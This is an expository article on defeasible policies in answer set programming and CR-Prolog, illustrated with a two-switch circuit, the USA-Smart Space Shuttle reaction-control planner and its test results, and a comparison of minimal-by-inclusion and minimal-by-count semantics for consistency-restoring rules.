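# Defeasible policies for agents: rules that may be broken only when no compliant plan exists

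## How an agent plans with a logic program

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding plans, which are courses of action that take the world from its present state to one in which a goal holds. A planner needs a description of which actions are possible and what they do. Many plans that fit this description are still unwanted, such as replacing every part of a machine to repair one of them. Designers therefore add policies, which mark some of the physically possible courses of action as acceptable or preferable. A compliant plan reaches the goal without violating any policy. No plan may violate a strict policy, but an agent may violate a defeasible policy only when no compliant plan exists.

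*The AAA Architecture* (Balduccini and Gelfond, 2008) showed how to write both strict and defeasible policies as rules of a logic program. The strict policies need only ordinary answer set programming, while the defeasible ones also need consistency-restoring rules (cr-rules), which an agent may apply only if the regular rules alone have no solution.

### Answer set programming

In answer set programming (ASP), the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver searches for one. The semantics goes back to Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988). A program is a set of rules of the form

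```
h ← l1, ..., lm, not lm+1, ..., not ln.
```

The part to the left of the arrow is the head, and the part to the right is the body. Each l is a literal, meaning an atom such as closed(sw1) or an atom preceded by ¬. Informally, an agent that believes l1 to lm, and has no reason to believe any of lm+1 to ln, must believe h. A rule with no body is a fact. The head may also consist of several literals joined by "or", and the agent must then believe at least one of them.

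The language has two negations. Classical negation, ¬p, means that p is false. Default negation, "not p", means only that the agent has no reason to believe p. An agent that has never inspected a bulb, for example, cannot conclude ¬broken(bulb), but "not broken(bulb)" still holds. Default negation is older, and Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) added classical negation to it in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*.

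An answer set is a set of literals that a rational agent may believe, given the program. For a program without "not", it is the smallest consistent set that contains the head of every rule whose body it contains. For a program with "not", one guesses a set S and tests it by deleting every rule whose body contains "not l" for some l in S, then deleting the remaining "not" expressions from the other rules. S is an answer set of the original program if it is an answer set of what is left.

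Dyoub, Costantini and De Gasperis, in *Answer set programming and agents* (2018), give an example small enough to work by hand:

```
q ← not p.
p ← not q.
```

Suppose S = {q}. We delete the second rule because its body contains "not q" and q is in S. We remove "not p" from the first rule because p is not in S, which leaves the fact q. The smallest set closed under that fact is {q}, which equals S, so {q} is an answer set. By symmetry, so is {p}. The empty set is not an answer set, because both rules become facts and yield {p, q}. The set {p, q} is not one either, because we delete both rules and can then derive neither atom. The program therefore has exactly two answer sets, and each is a coherent view of what is true.

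A constraint is a rule with an empty head. It discards every answer set in which its body holds, so adding the constraint "← q." to the program above leaves only {p}. A program with no answer set is inconsistent. The simplest example is the single rule "p ← not p", which supports p only when p is not believed, so neither {p} nor the empty set is an answer set. Balduccini (2005), in his doctoral dissertation, treats a constraint as shorthand for a rule of this form that takes effect when the constraint's body holds.

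*ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019) defines the standard input language of ASP solvers. In this language, a programmer can also write weak constraints, which an answer set may violate. Each weak constraint has a weight, which is the penalty for violating it, and a priority level. The solver adds up the weights of the violated weak constraints at each level and looks for an answer set with the lowest total at the highest level, using the totals at lower levels, in order, to break ties.

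### Fluents, actions and the two-switch circuit

To plan, an agent needs a model of how its world changes. A fluent is a property of the domain whose truth can change. A state specifies whether each fluent is true or false, and an action takes the world from one state to another. The transition diagram is a graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are labeled with actions. Each path through it is one physically possible course of events.

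Balduccini and Gelfond use a small electrical circuit as their example throughout. It has a battery, two bulbs (b1 and b2) and two safety switches (sw1 and sw2), where sw1 controls b1 and sw2 controls b2. The agent must unlock a switch before flipping it, and the switch then locks again automatically. The fluents are closed(SW) and locked(SW) for each switch, on(B) and ab(B) for each bulb, where "ab" (abnormal) means malfunctioning, and down(batt) for a flat battery. The agent can flip a switch, unlock a switch, or replace a bulb or the battery. It cannot control whether a bulb blows or the battery runs down. The model allows several actions to occur at the same step.

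Balduccini's dissertation gives the exact condition for an arrow labelled a to lead from state σ to state σ′. The action must be executable in σ, and

σ′ = Cn(E(a, σ) ∪ (σ ∩ σ′)).

Here E(a, σ) is the set of direct effects of the action, σ ∩ σ′ is what stays the same, and Cn adds the indirect consequences. Suppose sw1 is open and unlocked, b1 works and the battery is charged. The direct effects of flipping sw1 are that the switch is closed and locked. The bulbs that worked still work, and the battery is still charged. b1 now lights as an indirect consequence of the closed switch, the working bulb and the charged battery.

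Even this toy has nine fluents. If a bulb is lit exactly when its switch is closed, the bulb works and the battery is charged, seven of the nine can vary freely, which makes 128 states. The same design with ten switches and ten bulbs has more than two billion. Nobody draws such a diagram, and the agent stores a short set of laws that generates it. Balduccini and Gelfond write the main ones directly in ASP, with S standing for a step in time:

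```
¬holds(locked(SW),S+1) ← occurs(unlock(SW),S).

holds(closed(SW),S+1)  ← occurs(flip(SW),S), ¬holds(closed(SW),S).
¬holds(closed(SW),S+1) ← occurs(flip(SW),S), holds(closed(SW),S).

holds(on(B),S) ← connected(SW,B), holds(closed(SW),S),
                 ¬holds(down(batt),S), ¬holds(ab(B),S).
```

They describe the behaviour of the locks in words. As rules it comes to this:

```
holds(locked(SW),S+1) ← occurs(flip(SW),S).
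← occurs(flip(SW),S), holds(locked(SW),S).
```

The second of these is an executability condition, a law about what is physically impossible. Here, the switch cannot be flipped while it is locked. The rule has no head, so it is a constraint. *Logic Programs with Consistency-Restoring Rules* (Balduccini and Gelfond, 2003) uses the same form for a different circuit, to rule out closing a switch that is already closed.

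Two general axioms complete the model. They express inertia, the principle that things normally stay as they are. The first deals with fluents that are true:

```
holds(F,S+1) ← holds(F,S), not ¬holds(F,S+1).
```

The first axiom uses both negations. Under it, a fluent that holds now will hold at the next step unless there is reason to believe that it has become false. The second axiom applies the same rule to fluents that are false. Without inertia, the designer would have to list everything that each action leaves unchanged.

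### The observe-think-act loop

The "AAA" in the paper's title stands for Autonomous Agent Architecture, and the agent it describes runs in a cycle. The agent observes the world, explains anything unexpected and updates its knowledge. It then selects a goal and finds a plan for it. Finally, it executes part of the plan, records what it did and returns to observing. Dyoub and colleagues trace this observe-think-act cycle to work by Kowalski and Sadri in 1996.

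The design assumes that a transition diagram can model the world, that the agent observes correctly and remembers what happened, and that it normally notices the relevant events it did not cause. The agent executes only part of a plan before observing the world again, so it makes a new plan when something unforeseen happens.

Dyoub and colleagues doubt that ASP is suited to building a whole agent. They find ASP-based architectures too rigid when an agent has to react quickly, take the initiative or communicate, and would rather embed ASP as one module among several. They do recommend ASP for planning and commonsense reasoning, so their objection has little bearing on the planning step.

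### Planning as the search for an answer set

In answer set planning, one writes a logic program whose answer sets correspond to plans, and a solver searches for them. The program contains domain laws that describe the effects of actions, a rule that generates candidate courses of action, and a constraint that eliminates candidates that don't reach the goal. In *Answer Set Planning*, Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022) credit the idea to Subrahmanian and Zaniolo in 1995 and the name to Vladimir Lifschitz in 1999.

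In the circuit the agent starts with both bulbs off, both switches open and locked, and every component in working order. It wants b1 lit. The generating rule is

```
occurs(A,S) or ¬occurs(A,S) ← cS ≤ S < cS+n.
```

where A ranges over the agent's actions, cS is the current step (here 0) and n is the planning horizon, the greatest number of steps that a plan may have. The rule lets any action occur or not occur at any step up to the horizon. The agent has seven elementary actions, so a horizon of two steps gives fourteen yes-or-no choices and 16,384 combinations, before the domain laws strike out the impossible ones. Two more rules impose the goal:

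```
goal_achieved ← holds(on(b1),S).
← not goal_achieved.
```

With a horizon of one step the program has no answer set. Bulb b1 lights only if sw1 is closed, only a flip closes sw1, and the lock rules out a flip at step 0. With a horizon of two, the same reasoning run backwards fixes the plan. For b1 to be lit by step 2, sw1 must be closed by then. The flip must therefore occur at step 1, which requires sw1 to be unlocked at step 1, and only the action unlock(sw1) at step 0 brings that about. Every answer set then contains

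```
occurs(unlock(sw1),0), occurs(flip(sw1),1), holds(on(b1),2)
```

and the agent reads off the plan unlock(sw1), flip(sw1). The sequence unlock(sw2), flip(sw1) fails because it opens the wrong lock, and flip(sw1), unlock(sw1) fails because the order is wrong.

Locks of this kind are easy to overlook. In a later example of Balduccini and Gelfond's, the agent wants both bulbs lit, has just closed sw1 and finds that b1 has blown. It may not replace a bulb that is powered, so it has to open sw1, change the bulb, close sw1 again and then close sw2. Their printed five-action plan flips sw1 twice without unlocking it, so a solver using the locking rules above would reject it. Under those rules, the shortest plan with one action per step has seven actions.

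In *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog* (2003), Balduccini and Gelfond proved that a sequence of states and actions starting from a given state is a path in the transition diagram if and only if an answer set of the corresponding program defines it. Balduccini's dissertation extends the result to plans of a given length, provided that the domain is deterministic and the agent has complete information about the initial state. His algorithm finds a shortest plan by trying lengths 0, 1, 2 and so on until the program has an answer set. The dissertation also reports a planner for a real system, the reaction control system of the Space Shuttle, which has 12 tanks, 44 jets, 66 valves and 33 switches.

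### Policies, and the good bulb

The program above accepts plans besides the one just derived. For example, the agent can replace b2, even though b2 works, in the same step as it unlocks sw1. This plan also reaches the goal in two steps. A search for the shortest plan does not exclude it, because the search minimizes the number of steps and the needless replacement does not add one.

This is the gap that policies fill. By a policy Balduccini and Gelfond mean a description that picks out, from all the physically possible paths through the transition diagram, the ones that are also "acceptable or preferable". Their first example is "do not replace a good bulb", which they write as a plain constraint:

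```
← occurs(replace(B),S), ¬holds(ab(B),S).
```

Adding the policy to the planning program discards every answer set in which the agent replaces a working bulb, and the plan unlock(sw1), flip(sw1) remains. Because the policy uses ¬holds(ab(B),S), it forbids replacing a bulb that the agent believes to be good. If it used "not holds(ab(B),S)" instead, the agent could replace a bulb only if it had grounds to believe the bulb faulty, so it could not replace a bulb of unknown condition.

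The policy has the same form as the law about locked switches, with an empty head, an action and a condition. Balduccini and Gelfond note this but call the two "conceptually very different". The law describes the world. Nobody can flip a locked switch, so the law removes the arrow for that action from the transition diagram. A good bulb can be replaced as easily as a bad one, so the arrow for replacing it stays in the diagram, and the policy only bars the agent from choosing a path that uses it.

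This distinction exists only in the designer's understanding of the rules, so the solver cannot use it. Suppose the agent's record shows that somebody replaced a good bulb yesterday. If the policy applies to past steps as well as future ones, the program becomes inconsistent, just as it would if the record showed somebody flipping a locked switch. The agent will then look for a hidden cause of an event that needs no explanation. A designer can prevent this by limiting the policy to present and future steps, or by applying it only during planning.

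The policy is strict because the constraint has no exceptions. If the agent could reach its goal only by replacing a good bulb, the constraint would discard every answer set in which the agent reached it, and the agent would have no plan.

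## Writing a policy that the agent may break

A strict policy suits conduct that the agent should avoid even if it then fails to reach its goal. For other policies, the designer would rather see the goal reached and the policy broken. Balduccini and Gelfond give an example for the circuit: if at all possible, the agent should not have both switches closed at the same time. They write this policy as two rules:

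```
← holds(closed(sw1),S), holds(closed(sw2),S), not can_violate(p1).
```

and

```
r(p1): can_violate(p1) +← .
```

### The constraint, the inhibitor and the licence

The first rule is a constraint. Its first two conditions describe the unwanted conduct, which here is a state (both switches closed at step S) rather than an action such as replacing a bulb. With only these two conditions, the policy would be strict.

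The third condition, "not can_violate(p1)", where p1 names the policy, makes it possible to switch the constraint off. *Answer Set Based Design of Knowledge Systems* (Balduccini, Gelfond and Nogueira, 2006) calls such a condition the inhibitor and a policy of this form a soft requirement. If an answer set contains can_violate(p1), the condition fails and the constraint does not rule out that answer set, so the agent may break the policy.

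The second rule, named r(p1), is a cr-rule, marked by the plus sign. It lets the agent believe can_violate(p1) only if the regular rules alone have no answer set. Balduccini and Gelfond introduced cr-rules in 2003, when they extended answer set programming to the language CR-Prolog.

Everything depends on where the licence comes from. If no rule has can_violate(p1) in its head, no answer set contains the atom and the policy is strict. If the program contains the atom as a fact, the constraint never takes effect and there is no policy. A designer might also try the regular rule

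```
can_violate(p1) or ¬can_violate(p1).
```

but this would make the licence available at all times, and plans that break the policy would be as good as plans that keep it. The cr-rule makes the licence available only when the program is otherwise inconsistent.

The inhibitor must use default negation. If the designer wrote "¬can_violate(p1)" instead, the constraint would take effect only when the agent could derive that it is not allowed to violate the policy. No rule in the program lets the agent derive this, so the constraint would never discard anything.

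### One bulb, then both

Suppose that the agent again starts with both switches open and locked, and its goal is to have b1 lit within two steps. Without the policy, one of its plans is to unlock both switches at step 0 and flip both at step 1. This also lights b2, which the goal allows. With the policy, the constraint rules out this plan because both switches are closed at step 2 and can_violate(p1) doesn't hold. The plan unlock(sw1), flip(sw1) still satisfies the constraint, so the regular rules have an answer set. The cr-rule is therefore not used, and can_violate(p1) is not derived.

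Now let the agent want both bulbs lit at once. The designer replaces the rule that defines the goal with

```
goal_achieved ← holds(on(b1),S), holds(on(b2),S).
```

Each bulb is lit only while its switch is closed, so any plan that reaches this goal has both switches closed at some step. The policy conflicts with the goal itself, so without a licence no plan of any length can satisfy both. The regular rules therefore have no answer set, and the solver may apply r(p1). Once can_violate(p1) is in the answer set, the constraint no longer takes effect, and the agent can unlock both switches and then flip both. If it performs one action at a time, it needs four steps.

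The licence lifts only the policy. With a horizon of one step, the agent can't light even b1, with or without the licence, because the law that nobody can flip a locked switch has no inhibitor. Applying the cr-rule would leave the program inconsistent, so the agent would have no plan.

A small change to the goal can remove the conflict. If the designer asks only that each bulb be lit at some step, and not both at the same step, four steps are enough for a compliant plan:

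1. At step 0 the agent unlocks sw1.
2. At step 1 it flips sw1, which lights b1.
3. At step 2 it unlocks both switches.
4. At step 3 it flips both, which opens sw1 and closes sw2, so that b2 lights.

The two switches are never closed at the same time, and the cr-rule stays unused. This plan wouldn't fit within a horizon of two steps, so the agent would then use the cr-rule to break the policy.

### Where the pattern came from

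Cr-rules were not originally a device for policies. In his dissertation, Balduccini recounts that the ordinary programs for diagnosis returned reasonable explanations of unexpected observations, but often too many of them. He and Gelfond developed CR-Prolog to narrow these down. In the circuit, a diagnostic cr-rule looks like this:

```
r(blow_up(B),S): occurs(blow_up(B),S) +← .
```

It means that a bulb may blow at any step but rarely does, and it assigns no probability to this. The agent considers this event only when it can't otherwise explain its observations. If the agent closes sw1 and sees that b1 is dark, the observation contradicts its expectations, and assuming that b1 blew restores consistency.

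Balduccini later found that the same method works for planning if the violation of a requirement is treated as the rare event. In diagnosis, when an observation makes the program inconsistent, a cr-rule restores consistency by adding a hidden event that explains the observation. In planning, the program is inconsistent when no compliant plan can reach the goal, and a cr-rule then lets the agent violate a requirement.

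The likeness causes a problem when a designer puts both kinds of cr-rule into one program. Suppose that "do not replace a good bulb" is defeasible and somebody orders the agent to replace b1, which works. The solver can restore consistency either by licensing the violation or by assuming, without evidence, that b1 will blow first, in which case replacing it violates nothing. The AAA agent avoids this problem because its planning program contains no cr-rules for outside events.

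### Licences with a condition

The cr-rule for p1 has an empty body, so its licence is available in any situation where the agent needs it. A designer can restrict it by adding conditions. Balduccini illustrates this with a policy against skipping lunch, which the agent may break only after a big breakfast:

```
← skip(lunch), not allowed(skip(lunch)).

allowed(skip(lunch)) +← had(big_breakfast).
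```

The atom allowed(skip(lunch)) serves the same purpose here as can_violate(p1) did in the circuit. The agent can now skip lunch only if it has had a big breakfast and no plan that includes lunch exists.

| | Some plan includes lunch | No plan includes lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Big breakfast | The agent has lunch | The agent skips lunch |
| No big breakfast | The agent has lunch | The agent has no plan |

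The policy is strict in the bottom row because nothing can supply the licence. So the same two rules form a policy that is defeasible in some situations and strict in others.

It is easy to confuse this with a rule with exceptions, meaning a norm that doesn't apply in some cases. If the designer replaced the cr-rule with the regular rule

```
allowed(skip(lunch)) ← had(big_breakfast).
```

then a big breakfast would lift the policy outright, and the agent could skip lunch even on a day with plenty of time for it. The two versions differ only in the top left cell of the table. English wording tends to hide the difference. Balduccini and colleagues describe the cr-rule version by saying that after a big breakfast "you are allowed to skip lunch", which fits the regular rule better. The dissertation has the more careful "may possibly be allowed".

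An agent can also use its own plan to meet the condition of a conditional licence, because the solver checks the condition in the same answer set that describes the plan. For example, an agent that has not yet had breakfast could plan a big one and so obtain the licence to skip lunch. If the designer doesn't want this, the condition should refer to the situation at the time of planning, which no action in the plan can change.

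### One licence for the policy, or one for each step

The atom can_violate(p1) doesn't mention a step. Once an answer set contains it, the constraint is off for the whole plan, and the agent may keep both switches closed for as long as the plan lasts. The alternative is a separate licence for each step:

```
← holds(closed(sw1),S), holds(closed(sw2),S), not can_violate(p1,S).

r(p1,S): can_violate(p1,S) +← .
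```

Because S is a variable, the second line stands for a whole family of cr-rules, with one member for each step.

The two versions give different results when a violation is unavoidable at first and avoidable later. Suppose both switches start closed and locked, the agent wants b1 lit, and the horizon is two steps. The goal already holds at step 0, but so does the body of the constraint, and the agent can't change that. With a single licence, the agent uses it at step 0 and has no further reason to open either switch. With a licence for each step, it needs one for step 0 and another for step 1, because it must unlock a switch before flipping it. It doesn't need one for step 2, so the policy still applies there and every answer set contains a plan that opens one of the switches.

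Separate licences therefore keep the policy working after the first violation. They also let the solver distinguish a plan with one violation from a plan with ten, since the second uses more cr-rules. However, they make the program larger. With three policies, three subsystems and ten steps, one licence for each combination requires 90 cr-rules, instead of the three needed with one licence for each policy.

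### A planner for the Space Shuttle

Balduccini, in *USA-Smart* (2004), applied the pattern to the Reaction Control System (RCS) of the Space Shuttle, which manoeuvres the craft in orbit. To prepare a manoeuvre, the astronauts must open a leak-free path from the tanks to each jet that will fire. They flip switches that move the valves, and in normal conditions they find the right sequence in a manual.

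Faults such as a stuck valve or a leak can make that sequence useless. There are too many combinations of faults to plan for them all, so the flight controllers have to work out a new sequence. USA-Advisor, the Shuttle planner in Balduccini's dissertation, could find one for them, choosing among more than 200 actions. Nogueira (2005), in *Building Knowledge Systems in A-Prolog*, reports that USA-Advisor was handed over to United Space Alliance, the company that oversaw the Shuttle's operation. USA-Smart is its successor.

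USA-Advisor found correct plans, but some of them used the crossfeed or computer commands, which the controllers prefer to avoid. The crossfeed is a set of pipes that connects the left and right subsystems of the RCS. It supplies propellant to a subsystem that can't use its own because of a fault. NASA's policy was to use the crossfeed as sparingly as possible, to keep the propellant on the two sides balanced. The Shuttle's computer can move valves that the astronauts can't move with a switch, but while the Shuttle is in orbit, the controllers first have to modify the computer's software and upload the change.

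Neither policy could be strict, because with some faults the crossfeed or a computer command is the only way to get propellant to the jets. Adding exceptions would not have worked well either. Balduccini and Gelfond's *Model-Based Reasoning for Complex Flight Systems* describes a USA-Advisor rule whose exception is easy to state: no plan may open two paths to the same point in the plumbing unless the valves on them are stuck open. For the crossfeed, the exception would be "when the subsystem cannot use its own propellant", and whether that is true depends on the combination of faults and on what the astronauts can still do about them. Finding that out requires planning, so a defeasible policy leaves it to the planner.

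The rules for the crossfeed follow the pattern, with one licence for each subsystem R and time step T:

```
r1(R,T): xfeed_allowed(R,T) +← subsystem(R).

← occurs(A,T), opens_xfeed_valve(A),
  action_of(A,R), subsystem(R), not xfeed_allowed(R,T).
```

The constraint discards any plan in which an action of subsystem R opens a crossfeed valve at step T without a licence for that subsystem and step. USA-Smart allows each subsystem at most one action at a time, so each licence covers a single action. The rules for computer commands have the same shape:

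```
r2(R,T): ccs_allowed(R,T) +← subsystem(R).

← occurs(A,T), sends_computer_command(A),
  action_of(A,R), subsystem(R), not ccs_allowed(R,T).
```

The published versions of this second constraint contain a misprint: they have "occur(A,T)" where the rest of the program has "occurs(A,T)". If copied literally, the constraint would never take effect. The failure would be easy to miss, because the planner would still return correct plans, but they would be full of computer commands.

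Balduccini and colleagues describe a case without faults in which a manoeuvre needs jets on both the left and the right. The design of the RCS guarantees that each side can use its own tanks, and that the crossfeed would also work. Without the crossfeed policy, the planner's answer sets include both kinds of plan, and adding the policy leaves only plans that keep the crossfeed shut. If somebody then adds faults to the description so that only the crossfeed can feed the jets, the same program returns plans that use it, with no change to the policy.

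### A policy against needless actions

USA-Smart has a third policy, which concerns actions that contribute nothing to the goal. The forward, left and right subsystems work in parallel. If the forward jets can be ready after three steps and the left jets need five, the forward subsystem has two steps to spare, and the planner may fill them with pointless switch flips. As with the needless bulb replacement, searching for the shortest plan doesn't prevent this. Balduccini's remedy is to demand a licence for every action:

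```
r3(R,T): non_empty(R,T) +← subsystem(R).

← occurs(A,T), action_of(A,R), subsystem(R), not non_empty(R,T).
```

Only a plan in which nobody acts complies with this policy. Whenever a goal remains to be reached, the regular rules have no answer set, so the solver has to license violations. The encoding is the usual one, but it penalises each action and hardly works as a norm that the agent normally obeys.

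This has a side effect on the other two policies. CRMODELS, the solver behind USA-Smart, returned plans in order of the number of cr-rules they used, and it counted every licence equally. A plan with three subsystem actions, one of which opens a crossfeed valve, needs four licences: three to act and one for the crossfeed. A plan of the same length with five actions and no crossfeed needs five. CRMODELS returns the first plan before the second, even though only the second complies with the crossfeed policy. The planner can thus use the crossfeed just to save a few switch flips, although the policy is to avoid it "if at all possible".

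### The test on 800 problems

Balduccini compared USA-Smart with USA-Advisor on 800 problems from Nogueira's dissertation, which he dates to May 2003. Each problem specified a manoeuvre and a random set of 3, 5, 8 or 10 mechanical faults, but no electrical faults. He left out all preferences between the policies because CRMODELS handled them very inefficiently at the time. The planner again tried short plans first and stopped after ten steps. Among the shortest plans, it returned one that used the fewest licences.

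| Total over 800 problems | USA-Advisor | USA-Smart |
|---|---|---|
| Computer commands | 1,831 | 27 |
| Uses of the crossfeed | 187 | 10 |
| All actions | 4,601 | 4,024 |

The difference in the last row is the 577 irrelevant actions, about one in eight, that USA-Smart avoided. Its plan had fewer actions than USA-Advisor's in 327 of the 800 cases and never had more.

The drop in computer commands and crossfeed use is large, but USA-Advisor had no policy against either, so it had no reason to choose a switch over a command that moved the same valve. Most of these uses were avoidable, and the cr-rules removed them. Balduccini didn't test another method, such as a penalty for each command, so it's unclear whether cr-rules do this better. He also reports only totals, so one can't tell how many of the remaining 27 commands and 10 uses of the crossfeed were necessary. Some may have been trades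 of the kind just described, and a longer plan might have avoided others.

The planners may also have differed in the rule that generates candidate plans. In the version of USA-Advisor that Balduccini and Gelfond describe, each subsystem must perform exactly one action at every step until it reaches its own goal. USA-Smart lets a subsystem stand idle. If USA-Advisor ran with the stricter rule in this test, it had to fill spare steps with actions, and some of the 577 irrelevant actions, and perhaps some of the computer commands, resulted from that rule rather than from the missing policies.

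A second test makes it less likely that this explanation accounts for the whole result. The older planner's rule, as Balduccini and colleagues print it, allows "at most one action" per subsystem. They compared that planner with a version that added the three policies, using 2,000 problems, most of which included electrical faults. Computer commands and uses of the crossfeed together fell from 3,089 to 119. The policies also removed 1,595 of 8,102 actions, about a fifth.

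The better plans took longer to find. In the 2004 test, USA-Smart found many plans in seconds and most in under two minutes. It almost always finished within 20 minutes, the longest wait the Shuttle experts would accept. In about ten cases it took a few hours, which Balduccini attributed to a still largely unoptimized solver. The solver had improved by the second test, but the planner with policies still averaged 238 seconds per problem, compared with 11 without them, and it exceeded 20 minutes in 43 cases, compared with 2. Those runs used a Pentium 4 with 1.5 GB of memory, so the times don't indicate how long a present-day solver would need.

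## How the semantics decides that a violation is necessary

The Shuttle planner could open the crossfeed just to save a few switch flips because its solver counted licences. Balduccini and Gelfond's original definition of CR-Prolog instead compares sets of licences by inclusion, so one set is smaller than another only if it is a proper subset of the other. Under that definition, a plan with four licences and a plan with five can both be acceptable.

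### From cr-rules to ordinary rules

A cr-rule has the general form

```
r: h1 or ... or hk +← l1, ..., lm, not lm+1, ..., not ln.
```

where r is its name. If the body holds, the agent "may possibly" believe one of the literals in the head, but only as a last resort. A program of two rules is enough to show the effect:

```
p ← not q.
r1: q +← .
```

The regular rule has the answer set {p}, so the agent doesn't use r1. If the designer adds the fact ¬p, the regular rules contradict each other. The agent then uses r1 and believes q. This blocks the rule for p, so the answer set is {¬p, q}.

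Balduccini and Gelfond made this precise by translating the cr-rules into regular ones. Without preferences between cr-rules, which add one more comparison at the end, the definition has three steps:

1. Replace each cr-rule r with a regular rule that has the same head and body and the extra condition appl(r). No rule has appl(r) in its head, so the new rule has no effect until somebody assumes that atom.
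2. Choose any set of appl atoms, add them as facts and compute the answer sets of the resulting program. Each of these is a generalized answer set.
3. Discard a generalized answer set if another one exists whose appl atoms are a proper subset of its own. Delete the appl atoms from those that remain, which gives the answer sets of the original program.

The second step comes from abductive logic programming, in which a reasoner may assume atoms from a fixed list to explain something. The third step compares generalized answer sets only by their assumptions. A set with no assumptions eliminates every set that has any, however different their other contents are.

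Balduccini and Gelfond (2013), in *Language ASP{f} with Arithmetic Expressions and Consistency-Restoring Rules*, later gave a shorter definition that needs no appl atoms. A set of cr-rules is an abductive support if the program has an answer set once those rules are turned into regular rules by changing the arrow, and if no proper subset of them would also work. The answer sets of the program are those that some abductive support produces.

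### The circuit policy, step by step

In the circuit, the policy against having both switches closed has one cr-rule, which becomes

```
can_violate(p1) ← appl(r(p1)).
```

There is only one appl atom, so the solver can assume either nothing or appl(r(p1)). Both switches start open and locked, and the horizon is two steps.

| Goal | Answer sets with nothing assumed | Answer sets with appl(r(p1)) assumed | What remains |
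|---|---|---|---|
| b1 lit | Plans that never have both switches closed | The same plans, and plans that close both switches | Only the plans with nothing assumed |
| b1 and b2 lit at once | None | Plans that unlock both switches and then flip both | The plans that close both switches |

In the first row, the plan unlock(sw1), flip(sw1) appears twice, once without the licence and once with an unused licence. The third step discards the second copy and every plan that closes both switches. In the second row, the empty set of assumptions has no answer set, so there is nothing to compare with and the licence stays.

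### What "necessary" means

The licences in an answer set are necessary in the sense that no answer set manages with only some of them. This is weaker than it sounds, because the agent might have avoided all of these violations by committing different ones. Suppose that an agent has two ways to reach its goal. Plan a breaks policy p1, and plan b breaks both p2 and p3:

```
policy(p1).  policy(p2).  policy(p3).
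take(a) or take(b).

← take(a), not can_violate(p1).
← take(b), not can_violate(p2).
← take(b), not can_violate(p3).

r(P): can_violate(P) +← policy(P).
```

Of the eight possible sets of licences, all but the empty set, {p2} and {p3} yield an answer set. Two of these five are minimal by inclusion, {p1} and {p2, p3}, so the program has one answer set for each plan. The semantics does not rank plan a above plan b, although plan b breaks twice as many policies. Plan b would still have an answer set if it broke twenty policies and needed all twenty licences.

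A designer can check whether the agent could have reached the goal without breaking p1 by deleting the cr-rule for p1, which makes that policy strict, and running the program again. If the program still has an answer set, some minimal set of licences does not include the one for p1. If it has none, every answer set of the original program contains the licence for p1. In the example, plan b is still possible after the deletion, so the agent did not have to break p1.

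The same thing happens when a policy has a separate licence for each step. Suppose a delivery robot has a defeasible policy against driving over wet floor. One route crosses wet floor at step 1, and another does so at steps 2 and 3. Neither {1} nor {2, 3} contains the other, so both routes remain. A route that is wet at steps 2, 3 and 4 is ruled out because it needs the same licences as the second route, plus one for step 4. But a route that is wet from step 5 to step 9 remains, since it shares no wet step with the others.

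Separate licences for each step can also change when the agent breaks a policy. Suppose the goal is again to have both bulbs lit at once, now with a horizon of three steps. The agent could unlock both switches at step 0 and flip both at step 1. Both switches would then be closed at step 2, and because they would have locked again, they would still be closed at step 3. This plan needs licences for steps 2 and 3. If the agent delays one flip until step 2, it needs a licence only for step 3. Since {3} is a proper subset of {2, 3}, the semantics keeps only the plans that delay the violation until the last step. With a single licence for the whole policy, the agent could choose either timing.

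Inclusion gets rid of violations that serve no purpose. In Balduccini and Gelfond's planning example, an agent with two guns wants to kill a turkey, and each action at each step has its own cr-rule. An ordinary planner may load both guns and fire only one, but the planner with cr-rules returns just two plans, each of which loads one gun and fires it. They described the task as finding the plans with the fewest actions. Inclusion finds them here because each wasteful plan contains one of these two. It would also have kept a longer plan that used some other method and contained neither.

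### Counting the licences

Balai, Gelfond and Zhang (2013), in *SPARC*, defined an abductive support as a set of cr-rules that restores consistency when no set with fewer rules does. Gelfond co-wrote another paper that year that defines the term differently, so readers have to check which definition a given work or solver follows.

The two definitions agree whenever a compliant plan exists, because the empty set is the smallest in both senses. A support with the fewest rules is also minimal by inclusion, since any proper subset would have fewer rules. Minimizing the number of rules therefore never adds an answer set, and it often removes some.

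In the example with three policies, counting leaves only plan a, so the robot takes the route with one wet step. Most designers would want this if all the violations were equally serious. However, every answer set then contains the licence for p1, even though the agent could reach its goal without breaking p1. Under counting, a violation that occurs in every answer set may still be avoidable, and the designer has to delete the cr-rule to find out.

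Counting licences also makes the result depend on how the designer divides them up. Suppose p1 has a single licence and p2 has one for each step. A plan that breaks p1 for ten steps uses one licence, so it ranks above a plan that breaks p2 for two steps and uses two. If p1 also had a licence for each step, the second plan would rank higher, because the first would use ten licences. A designer who gave p1 a single licence to keep the program small would unintentionally make repeated violations of p1 count as one.

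CRMODELS returns plans with fewer licences first, so an agent that takes the first plan gets one with the fewest licences, even if its designer intended to use the 2003 definition.

### When one licence brings another

In ordinary answer set programming, no answer set is a proper subset of another. Logicians call this the antichain property. It fits the principle that a rational agent should believe nothing it isn't forced to believe. Phan (2018), in *Syntactic Conditions for Antichain Property in Consistency Restoring Prolog*, studied when programs with cr-rules keep it. The following program does not:

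```
a.
¬a ← not b, not c.
b ← c.
r1: b +← .
r2: c +← .
```

The regular rules support both a and ¬a unless the agent believes b or c. Applying r1 gives the answer set {a, b}. Applying r2 gives {a, b, c}, because b follows from c. The second answer set contains the first, but each needs just one cr-rule, so comparing the applied cr-rules by inclusion or by number doesn't eliminate the larger answer set.

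This can cause trouble with policies. Suppose a designer decides that permission to break a major policy p1 also covers a minor policy p2, and writes

```
can_violate(p2) ← can_violate(p1).
```

If the goal requires breaking only p2, the solver can apply the cr-rule for p2 or the one for p1. Either choice gives a support with one member, so both supports are minimal. If the solver applies the rule for p1, the agent is allowed to break p1 as well as p2, and some of the resulting plans break p1 unnecessarily.

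Phan proved that two conditions together rule this out. Both apply to a graph whose nodes are the literals. For every rule, the graph has an arrow from each body literal that isn't preceded by "not" to each literal in the head. The graph must have no cycles, and no path may lead from the head of one cr-rule to the head of another.

The standard encoding of a policy meets the second condition, because the licence appears only after "not" in a constraint and no arrow leaves it. The circuit's planning rules also meet the first condition, because their arrows lead forward in time or from a switch to its bulb. The rule that derives one licence from another creates the forbidden path.

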